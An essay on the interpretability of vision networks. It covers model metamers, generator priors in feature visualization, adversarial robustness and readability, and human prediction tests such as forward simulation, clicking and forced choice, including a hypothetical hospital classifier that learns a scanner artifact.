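Model metamers are roughly the reverse of adversarial examples. They produce nearly the same activations in a network as a photograph does, but may look nothing like it to a person.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, chose a stage of a network and recorded the activations $A$ that a photograph produced there. They started a second image from random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps to shrink

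$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A'$ holds the second image's activations. They used no image prior. Each stage of the network computes its activations from the one before, so an image that matches the photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage, including the label. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if the network gave it the photograph's label and if the match was far closer than chance would explain, judged against a million random pairs of training images.

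They made metamers of 400 photographs in 16 categories and asked people to identify them. Each participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, then 16 icons, and clicked the icon for the object in the image. Random guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so they couldn't recognise a metamer by remembering its original.

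Metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks still resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them well. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to guessing at the last ones, where many of the images look like noise. The networks themselves still labelled these images as accurately as the photographs. Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in people's answers to the late-stage images, so there is no sign that the images suggested a particular wrong object. Networks that learned without labels and networks that recognise speech gave similar results.

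A metamer shows what information a stage of the network discards. If a patch of static and a photograph of a bear produce the same activations, that stage has discarded whatever lets people tell the two apart. A single accurate picture doesn't have to look strange, because at every stage the natural photograph matches its own activations perfectly and is therefore as accurate as the strangest metamer. But a set of pictures has to include the strange ones to show accurately what the stage responds to. Someone who sees only the natural images in the set will wrongly assume that the stage produces these activations only for something bear-like.

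The strange images researchers find depend partly on how they search. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* cautions that any experiment uses only a small subset of the metamers that exist, and that the method of generating them can strongly influence the outcome. Feather and colleagues accept that their search may not sample metamers evenly, but uneven sampling couldn't explain why unrecognisable metamers exist at all.

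Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of the strangeness is therefore specific to the individual network, and the limits of human eyesight can't explain it.

If so, matching several networks at once should remove some of it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by switching between networks every few steps. Groups of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, produced natural-looking and recognisable metamers even at late stages. Groups of transformers trained to resist adversarial examples produced images that looked natural but scored low on recognisability. This suggests that an image can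 look natural without showing anything identifiable, but the scores came from programs that used other networks in place of people, so the result needs a human test.

Feather and colleagues also tested how a prior changes metamers. While matching activations in AlexNet, an older classifier, they penalised total variation, which favours smoother images, and extreme pixel values. People recognised more of the resulting images, though still far fewer than they recognised photographs. But the images also tended to be less accurate, because their activations matched less well. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 images from the network's first stage met the criteria for a match.

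### Content from the network and content from the generator

A penalty that is too strong at least leaves a measurable mismatch. The effect of a learned generator is harder to detect. A generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$, called a code, into an image, and the computer searches for the code whose image most activates the unit. By the chain rule, the direction in which the search moves is

$$\nabla_z\, a(G(z)) = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x\, a(x), \qquad x = G(z)$$

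where $J$ records how each pixel changes with each number in the code. The second factor holds every change to the pixels that would raise the activation. Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ keeps only the part that the generator can produce. If no small change to the code produces fine stripes, the unit's response to fine stripes has no effect on the search, however strong it is.

Generators also add content of their own. For a unit that responds only to fur, a generator trained on photographs may draw a whole dog on a lawn. The picture looks the same whether the unit responds to fur alone or to the whole dog. MACO avoids generators because Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's. Zhou and colleagues, who do use a generative model, acknowledge that pursuing naturalness too far produces generic images that don't show the feature.

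*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) offers some evidence in favour of generators. Its experiments applied a generator to classifiers trained on odd images, including cut-up objects, photographs with altered colours and blurred photographs. The resulting pictures had matching oddities, so the generator hadn't simply turned everything into a beautiful photograph. This is a sensible control, but people can easily see all three oddities, so it provides little evidence about whether a generator would preserve a pattern that people can't see.

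Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used a generator to make images for a standard ResNet-50. The images lacked the high-frequency patterns that usually appear in the preferred images of standard networks. Tausani and colleagues infer that the generator strongly biased the search towards the statistics of natural images. Someone who saw only these images would have no reason to suspect that the network responds to high-frequency patterns.

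Researchers can partly separate the network's contribution to a picture from the generator's by changing one and holding the other fixed. If two networks give different pictures with the same generator, the difference must come from the networks. Features that the pictures share could still come from either the networks or the generator.

### A hypothetical case: the scanner pattern

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect a lung disease in scans. The hospital has two scanners, and the one in the emergency ward adds a faint ripple to every image, a regular alternation of one grey level in 256 that no radiologist can see. If 90 per cent of the scans with the disease come from that scanner, but only 10 per cent of the scans without the disease do, the classifier can be right 90 per cent of the time by checking only for the ripple, so it learns to use the ripple.

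A researcher now visualises the output unit for the disease by maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, the activation minus a penalty for unnaturalness. Say there are two candidate images:

| Image | Activation $s$ | Penalty $R$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.2$ | Score at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong stripes on grey | 6 | 10 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Healthy-looking lung tissue | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

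With the weak prior, the researcher sees stripes and may think to ask an engineer about the scanners, but with the strong prior, the researcher sees healthy-looking tissue. A radiologist might then conclude that the classifier has found a subtle sign in the tissue, or that the classifier is poor. Either way, no one would check the scanners. The winning image changes when $\lambda$ passes about 0.44, although the classifier stays the same. When the hospital later replaces the faulty scanner, the classifier loses its main source of evidence.

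A defender of naturalness can answer that the researcher chose the wrong prior. If half of the hospital's scans come from patients with the disease, then half contain the ripple, so rippled images are natural by the standard of the training data. Suppose the ripple raises a scan's activation by 4 and nothing else affects it. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, with $\beta = 1$, rippled scans would make up $e^4/(e^4+1)$ of the explanation, or about 98 per cent.

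This answer is correct, but it doesn't help the radiologist, who would see only ordinary scans because the ripple in nearly all of them is invisible. Someone would have to amplify the ripple to make it visible, which would make the scans look unnatural. An accurate picture can look natural when the pattern is faint, but then the viewer misses the pattern.

### The objection that unreadable pictures explain nothing

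The stripes helped because somebody could make sense of them. People get nothing consistent from most late-stage metamers, and a picture that nobody can make sense of doesn't explain anything. I would grant this objection for a single image of static.

The strength of this argument depends on what the static is used for, though. Static is useless as a description of a unit, but it can be valuable as a warning that a tidier picture has left something out, even before anyone knows what that is.

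Readability also depends partly on what viewers know and what they are trying to do. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label a computer would most likely give an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most images. Some patterns that look meaningless to someone trying to name an object may therefore be partly legible to someone trying to predict the computer's label.

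### Networks trained to give readable pictures

Ilyas and colleagues propose building the human prior into the network's training rather than altering the picture. The usual method is adversarial training. At each step, a computer slightly alters the training images in the way that most increases the network's errors, and the network learns to label them correctly. Networks trained this way are called robust. Their gradients, displayed as pictures of which pixels matter, tend to look more meaningful to people.

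A simplified model in the same paper explains why. Two classes have bell-curve distributions with averages $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same variances. The best classifier weights each pixel by its average divided by its variance and adds up the results. These weights are also the gradient.

Take an image with two independent pixels. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages only +0.2 and −0.2, but its variance is 0.01. It is much fainter and much steadier, which makes it the better predictor. Ordinary training gives the pixels weights of 1 and 20, so a picture of the gradient shows almost nothing except the faint pixel. Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with a larger one:

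$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here $\lambda$ isn't the penalty weight from before but a number that gets smaller as the adversary gets stronger. At $\lambda = 10$ the weights become about 0.84 and 1.46. The gradient now shows both pixels and lies much closer to the visible difference between the classes. Accuracy drops from about 99 to 91 per cent, because the classifier makes less use of its best evidence. (Ilyas and colleagues note that in other settings robustness costs no accuracy.)

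In this example the picture became more readable because the classifier changed. It describes the robust classifier accurately but is misleading about the original. That is fine for a hospital willing to use the robust classifier, but the picture doesn't explain a network already in use.

In experiments on real networks, Feather and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable to people. It helped in every variant they tried, whereas training on random alterations of the same size didn't bring the same benefit. Late-stage metamers were still less recognisable than photographs. Robustness itself doesn't seem to be the cause of the improvement. Across 26 vision networks, robustness correlated with recognisability at 0.73, but mainly because the adversarially trained networks as a group did better than the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained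 networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort images into 12 categories. People recognised the preferred images of a robust ResNet-50 about as accurately as photographs, and those of a standard ResNet-50 relatively poorly. The same generator made both sets, so the difference must come from the networks. Tausani and colleagues then searched for images that differed as much as possible from a photograph at a chosen layer while keeping the output unit's activation close to its original level. When the chosen layer was deeper, people found the robust network's images harder to recognise and the standard network's easier. The robust network's advantage was therefore smallest at the deepest layer, which its preferred images did not show.

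### Recognising the picture and understanding the network

Feather and colleagues point out that a model that merely copied its input would pass their test. Each of its metamers would be the original photograph, so people would recognise them all without learning anything about how recognition works. Recognisable metamers are evidence that a network resembles people in some of what it ignores, but people could recognise the images without knowing about that resemblance.

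Likeness to people might still help them understand a network, if they could use their own perception to predict what the network will do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how well this works in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They made 1,008 images that two robust classifiers labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They used a generator because earlier attempts to make robust classifiers disagree by optimising pixels directly had often produced unrecognisable images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

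People's choices matched each of the four classifiers 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choices 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The average across the four classifiers had to be about 50 per cent, because anyone who agreed with one classifier in a pair disagreed with the other. However, no single classifier scored well above that average, and simulations showed that one whose categories matched people's would have scored at least 85 per cent.

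These images were also a hard test for the four classifiers, because Reznik and colleagues had designed them to expose disagreements. Another 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Someone who used their own judgments to predict those of one of the 17 classifiers would have been wrong on about a third of the images, compared with half for random guessing.

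## The case for testing prediction instead of appearance

If people wrongly predict a unit's response to a third of the images, that error rate is informative whatever the images look like, and no rating of the images would have revealed it. Some researchers therefore want to measure prediction directly instead of asking people to judge appearance. They treat understanding as an ability, so someone who can't predict how a unit will respond to photographs they haven't seen doesn't understand the unit, however clear its picture seemed.

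*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. People call it interpretable because they can form a mental model of it and work out its answer to a new input. The same standard should apply to a network with millions of weights, even if people can predict its answers less often.

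### Tests with a right answer

The case for testing prediction began with a complaint about evidence. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that researchers mostly evaluated interpretability by some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this was reasonable up to a point, since people are the right subjects for a test of whether people understand something. But this standard can't show which of two sensible-looking methods is better, or whether a method that suits one task suits another.

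Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. The most direct give real users a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a system's help. Cheaper ones give ordinary people a simplified task. The cheapest involve no people and compute a formal proxy, which they consider most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it.

One of the simplified tasks they suggest is asking people which of two explanations is better. This question has no right answer, so the responses are still perceptual judgments, even though they can be counted. The other tasks they suggest have right answers. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to give the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and has to say what change to the input would change the output.

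Both tasks work for single units. Take unit 143, whose picture looks like a dog's head although "dog fur" describes the unit better. In forward simulation, a person would predict whether the fur-coloured spoon activates the unit. In counterfactual simulation, they would start from a dog photograph that activates it and propose a change that would stop the activation. Someone who thinks the unit responds to dogs' heads would cover the head, while someone who thinks it responds to fur would smooth out the coat. Running both altered photographs through the network shows who is right without relying on either person's impression of the picture.

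Leavitt and Morcos (2020) similarly argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that explanations should be stated as hypotheses an experiment could refute. They warn that a vivid picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful, and recommend distrusting an explanation more the more intuitive it feels. For example, "Unit 143 is about dogs" is too vague to be wrong, while "Unit 143 is more active on the spoon than on a hairless dog" could easily be wrong and can be tested in minutes.

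### Learning to predict a classifier

The 2021 study by Colin and colleagues turned forward simulation into a measurement. Participants studied photographs together with a classifier's answers and tried to work out its rule. Some of them also saw an explanation of each answer. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers to new photographs. Write $f$ for the classifier, $\psi^{(K)}$ for people who studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ for people who studied the same examples without them. The usefulness of the explanations is

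$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

A value of 1.2 means that people who studied with explanations were right 1.2 times as often as people who studied without them.

Nobody saw explanations during the test, because an explanation could give away the classifier's answer. If every image classified as "wolf" had a red border and every "husky" a blue one, people could predict the classifier's answers perfectly and still know nothing about how it reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg's program that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong gives away information in the same way.

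The explanations were heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that mattered most to the classifier's answer. Colin and colleagues compared six ways of making them. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the checks. Each person saw only one kind of heatmap, or none. In each of three rounds, they studied five examples and predicted the classifier's answers for seven photographs. A control group saw maps that a program had computed from the photograph without using the classifier.

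In the first of three tasks, the classifier separated huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it separated the leaves of two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. In the third, it separated kit foxes from red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier misclassified about half of the photographs, so participants who simply named the animal correctly would have predicted its answers no better than chance.

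| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With Grad-CAM, participants correctly predicted the biased classifier's output about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent without a heatmap. On the leaves, Grad-CAM was not significantly better than no heatmap, while saliency maps, which had barely helped with the huskies, did as well as any other method. No method helped with the foxes. Leavitt and Morcos cite two earlier experiments with similarly modest results. In one, heatmaps didn't improve people's predictions of how a program would answer questions about images, and in the other they improved predictions only weakly.

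Colin and colleagues infer from their control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their evidence for this is weak, since the control maps slightly lowered scores in two tasks and slightly raised them in the third.

One standard way to measure a heatmap's faithfulness is to blank out the pixels it marks as most important and record how far the classifier's score drops. This measure didn't predict usefulness, and in the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. A complete list of a network's weights would also be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone form a mental model.

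Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A map may mark the ears of both species without showing whether the classifier responds to their shape or their colour. To check, they compared the marked regions of the two classes using a perceptual similarity metric, a program that estimates how alike two images look to people. The more alike the regions were by this measure, the less the heatmaps helped. The pattern fits their explanation, but it comes from three tasks that also differed in many other ways.

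### Passing by elimination

A prediction test can still mislead if people can answer correctly without understanding anything. Another study led by Colin, published in 2026, found that this can happen in the forced-choice task Borowski and colleagues had used. People in that task see one set of images that strongly activate the unit and another set that barely activate it. If the weakly activating set is full of corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, people can correctly choose the other photograph even if they have no idea what the unit responds to.

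To find out how much this matters, Colin and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, two networks from an earlier comparison by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues. They ranked 50,000 images by how strongly each activated the unit and replaced the strongly activating set with images from around position 25,000. These images carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have been right half the time if the task measured only understanding. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials with 46 people).

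In the earlier comparison, the scores with informative images were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer, so ResNet-50 seemed slightly more interpretable. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 gains 23.0 points and the transformer gains 26.4, which reverses the ranking.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40.0 points above its baseline, and the transformer could gain 46.4. ResNet-50 achieved 57.5 per cent of its possible gain and the transformer 56.9 per cent, which is practically a tie. But either correction removes the reason for thinking that people understood ResNet-50 better.

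### Clicking on a feature

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with tasks that had no wrong photograph to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs (supervised training). The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks, and were all about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text.

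The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split each network's final activations into features. To find features that the network relies on, they picked one image from each of 559 broad categories and took the three features that contributed most to classifying it. For each feature, participants saw a MACO visualization, nine natural examples, and heatmaps marking where the feature was active in those examples. Participants then either clicked the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature and rated their confidence in the description from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

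Raw clicks aren't comparable across features, because a feature that is active over most of a photograph is easier to hit than one confined to an eye. The score therefore uses ranks. Let $p$ be the fraction of the new photograph's heatmap that is no more active than the point the person clicked, and $p_\mu$ the same fraction for the heatmap's mean activation. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

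Suppose the mean activation lies at the 80th percentile, as it might for a small, concentrated feature. A click at the 95th percentile is three quarters of the way from the mean to the top, so it scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.20 = 0.875$. A click at the 40th percentile scores $0.5 \times 0.40/0.80 = 0.25$.

A score of 0.5 corresponds to clicking on a spot of average activation, although Colin and colleagues treat it as chance. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile. In this example, the mean lies at the 80th percentile, so a random click would land below it 80 per cent of the time, scoring 0.25 on average, and above it 20 per cent of the time, scoring 0.75 on average. The overall average is 0.35. Random clicking averages 0.5 when a feature's mean lies at the 50th percentile, so the scale puts concentrated features at a disadvantage compared with spread-out ones. People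 rarely click at random, however, and someone who ignored the explanation and always clicked on the main object could score well if features tend to be active on objects.

The table gives the results, with clicking scores multiplied by 100. "Fit" is how well a description matches the most active parts of the natural examples, as measured by CLIP, which is also one of the six networks. Mismatched descriptions and images average a fit of 0.19. "Agreement" is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

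| Network | Clicking | Fit | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of its size on clicking, fit and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2 even though it had the lowest clicking score, so ranking these networks by how well people felt they understood them would have put the wrong one first.

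DINOv2's last place depends partly on the method used to locate where a feature is active. The heatmaps came from RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the effect. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with another method, HSIC, SigLIP came last and DINOv2 second to last. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The claim that supervised networks have more interpretable features is therefore better supported for ViT-B than for ViT-S, and the size of the gap is uncertain.

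In the describing task, CLIP scores the answers without using the network under study, so the task isn't strictly a prediction test. Colin and colleagues accept this limitation because they know of no reliable way to check free-form descriptions against these networks. Ji and colleagues' test with generated pictures might offer one.

### What the best-understood networks had in common

Better performance on standard tasks, such as classifying photographs, was not associated with more interpretable features. Features were more interpretable when activations were more concentrated, and concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with clicking scores. People can point to something definite when the active region is small, but when it is diffuse they have to guess what its parts have in common.

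The researchers also compared each network's similarity judgments with people's. For coarse judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass, agreement with people correlated with clicking scores at 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 on another, though the second correlation wasn't statistically significant. For judgments about fine visual differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, agreement didn't correlate significantly with clicking scores on either dataset (−0.41 and 0.20).

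If this holds up, it counts against judging networks by how closely their perception of detail resembles ours. A network could match people on fine visual similarity and still have features that people can't locate. Features seem to be easier to locate when the network groups things into the broad categories that people use.

However, all of these correlations rest on six networks, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual threshold for significance, and a real effect of fine similarity could easily have gone unnoticed. A companion paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, reports that agreement on fine similarity was uniformly high across the networks it tested, so it couldn't predict much about how they differed. The positive results also need caution, because the main analysis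 includes 27 correlations between a network property and an interpretability measure, of which six were significant. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that concentrated activations and coarse agreement may be correlated across networks, in which case six networks are too few to tell which of them matters.

### Why extremes don't determine the rest

The clicking scores show that people can often use strongly activating images to predict a feature. Geirhos and colleagues proved that nothing guarantees this. They consider an ideal feature visualization, which finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations and reports both values. They then ask how well anyone could predict the activation $f(x)$ of any other image $x$ from this information.

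One safe strategy ignores the images and always guesses the value halfway between the two activations. If the lowest activation is $\ell$ and the highest is $h$, this guess is never wrong by more than half of the range:

$$\Big| f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell + h) \Big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(h - \ell)$$

According to the theorem, no method of predicting a unit's response from the images can guarantee an error below half of the unit's range on every input. For any unit and any method, there is a possible unit with the same extremes for which the method is wrong by at least that much on some input.

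The proof needs only two simple functions. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, the brightness of a patch, running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Brightness $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units reach their minimum at black and their maximum at white, so a feature visualization can show the same black patch and the same white patch for each. At medium grey, unit A is inactive and unit B is fully active. Someone who has seen only the extremes has to make the same prediction $g$ for both. The errors are $g$ for unit A and $1 - g$ for unit B, which add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The person can't even tell whether grey is closer to the minimum or the maximum. (Unit A has other minima besides black, but tilting the flat stretches very slightly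 would remove the ties and leave the argument intact.)

It doesn't help to know that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation never falls as the input rises, which is true of both A and B. Geirhos and colleagues find a full guarantee only for functions far simpler than any useful unit, such as a straight line with a single input. Showing the top five or ten photographs instead of one synthetic image doesn't help in principle either, because two units can share all of those photographs and still respond differently to other images.

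A less artificial example, which Leavitt and Morcos take from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, is a unit that responds to random noise. Noise looks like television static, but the single most probable noise image is plain grey, because each pixel is more likely to be near the average than near any other value. A search for the image that most strongly activates the unit may therefore end in a grey square, which wouldn't make a viewer think of static.

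The theorem concerns the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they don't know how often training produces them. The theorem is also compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that people do better than chance with feature visualizations. The way people interpret the pictures may happen to be right for many units in real networks. But for each of those units, there is a possible unit with the same pictures that people would misinterpret, and a person can't tell from the pictures alone which of the two they are looking at.

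This is a good argument for testing predictions, and it applies to natural-looking pictures as much as to strange ones. It also suggests a simple improvement. Adding one picture, of the grey patch with its activation, would be enough to tell unit A from unit B. Other pairs of units would still share all three pictures, but adding images that activate a unit weakly or moderately should rule out many wrong guesses that the extremes leave open.

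### Predicting a unit without knowing how it works

A weakness of the tests is that people can pass many of them by matching appearances. For example, they see nine photographs with wet fur in the active region, find wet fur in the new photograph, and click on it. They can do this without knowing anything about how the network computes the feature or what it does with the result.

In an extreme case from Chiaburu and colleagues, the successful predictor never saw an image. One program divided each photograph into a grid of 16 squares and described each square in words. A language model then read the descriptions of five photographs that strongly activated a feature, along with the activation in each square, and proposed a description of the feature. Finally, it predicted the activations for ten other photographs from their descriptions.

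For a feature that responds to branches, the model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.66, compared with an average of 0.51 for people. For one that responds to water, the figures were 0.88 and 0.63. The survey was small, with 16 people and two features. In a separate run, shuffling the descriptions reduced the average score to about zero, so the model was using their content. It matched descriptions to activations without access to the network's workings.

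How well a person can do by matching pictures depends on the test photographs. If half of them show wet dogs and the other half show aeroplanes, almost any resemblance is enough to sort them. If they include dry dogs, wet carpets and the spoon, the person has to have identified what the examples share. Someone who can sort those correctly knows what the unit responds to, and it seems too strict to discount that knowledge because it came from comparing pictures.

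People who can predict a unit's responses may still know nothing about what it contributes to the network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a coherent set of top examples may not establish that a feature influences the network's output at all. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron in a text-predicting network that tracked whether the text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

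Leavitt and Morcos ran a broader experiment on units that respond selectively to particular classes. Removing such units from a trained network is an imperfect test of their importance, because the network has learned to work with them. They therefore trained networks with a penalty that discouraged selective units from forming. Although class-selective units are among the easiest to name and predict, these networks mostly did not need them, and some performed better without them.

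Defenders of prediction can answer this objection by also asking people to predict what would happen if someone removed the neuron, since that question has a right answer too. Leavitt and Morcos show how to sharpen a claim so that it makes this kind of prediction. The claim that selective neurons are the foundation of a network can't be refuted, while the claim that such neurons exist can be tested but means little if confirmed. A much better claim is that removing the neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and will reduce it more for more selective neurons. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing the combination should do more damage. Lee and colleagues similarly require claims meant to help fix a network to have a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. They think current methods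 still struggle to meet these conditions.

Someone might answer every such question correctly without understanding the network. With a complete list of the weights and enough time, a person could calculate any activation, and the effect of removing any unit, by doing the network's arithmetic on paper. Most people would say this person had executed the network without understanding it. Experimenters avoid this problem by limiting participants to a few minutes and not allowing calculators.

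But those limits can also make people who do understand fail the test. In the hypothetical hospital whose classifier relies on a faint ripple from one scanner, an engineer who discovered the ripple would know why the classifier answers as it does. But the ripple is invisible, so the engineer would be no better than anyone else at predicting the classifier's answers by looking at scans. The engineer would get nearly all of them right with a program that measures the ripple.

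## Whether more natural explanations help people predict the network

Photographs are fully natural, so if naturalness helps people predict a unit's responses, people who study photographs that strongly activate the unit should do better than people who study synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues compared the two. The researchers had intended the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them.

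### Choosing between two photographs

Ten people who knew this kind of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels of GoogLeNet, most of them chosen at random. For each channel, they saw nine images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The 18 images were either all synthetic, made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, or all photographs. They then picked which of two new photographs strongly activates the channel. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images, 92 per cent with photographs, and about half the time with no images to study.

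A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied how many images people saw. With one strongly activating image, they were right 73 per cent of the time if it was a photograph and 64 per cent if it was synthetic. With nine images of each kind, the scores were 91 and 72 per cent. The extra images added 18 points for photographs and 8 for synthetic images. This makes sense if people learn from what the photographs have in common. Nine photographs of dogs on different backgrounds, for instance, mostly rule out the background as the cause of the activation. Variety can't be the whole explanation, though, because people scored nine points higher with a single photograph than with a single synthetic image.

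Results also varied widely between channels. For the channel that people found hardest with synthetic images, four of the ten participants chose correctly with those images and nine did with photographs. For the channel they found hardest with photographs, four chose correctly with photographs and nine with synthetic images. There were only ten answers per channel, and picking out the extremes exaggerates the contrast. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that photographs are the better explanation of every unit. Borowski and colleagues suspect that a channel becomes hard to predict when the images that illustrate it are too diverse.

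*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task to nine networks and 767 units, with more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people online. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two. People who studied photographs were right about 80 per cent of the time when the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones. Colin and colleagues later measured the guessing level for two of the nine networks.

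One of the nine networks was a robust ResNet-50, whose visualizations tend to be cleaner and more coherent. When people studied synthetic images, they predicted its units significantly better than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. This is some evidence that synthetic images become more useful as they become more natural. The robust network's units may instead have been easier to predict from any images, but this is less likely because the differences between networks were mostly not significant when people studied photographs. Even for the robust network, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images.

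### Choosing between two covered patches

Advocates of synthetic images had a reply to these results. Optimisation is supposed to isolate what activates a unit from what usually appears with it in photographs, so synthetic images should be better for predicting what happens when someone changes part of a photograph.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on 18 channels of GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two versions of it, each partly covered by a plain square 40 per cent as wide and as high as the image. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one version and least in the other. Participants had to choose the version that activates the channel more.

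The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 people in each of five groups. One group saw no explanations. The other groups saw either nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mixture of the two, or nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most. The researchers also repeated the earlier task online with 260 people to check whether running it online affected the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both tasks.

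| Task | No images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first laboratory experiment | about 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Two photographs, second laboratory experiment | not tested | 72 | 91 |
| Two photographs, online | not tested | 65 | 84 |
| One photograph with two covered patches, online | 60 | 68 | 66–67 |

The range in the last cell also covers the mixed and blurred sets. Every kind of explanation helped a little, and none helped significantly more than another. The synthetic images didn't have the advantage their advocates expected, and the photographs no longer had their 10 to 19 point lead from the other task.

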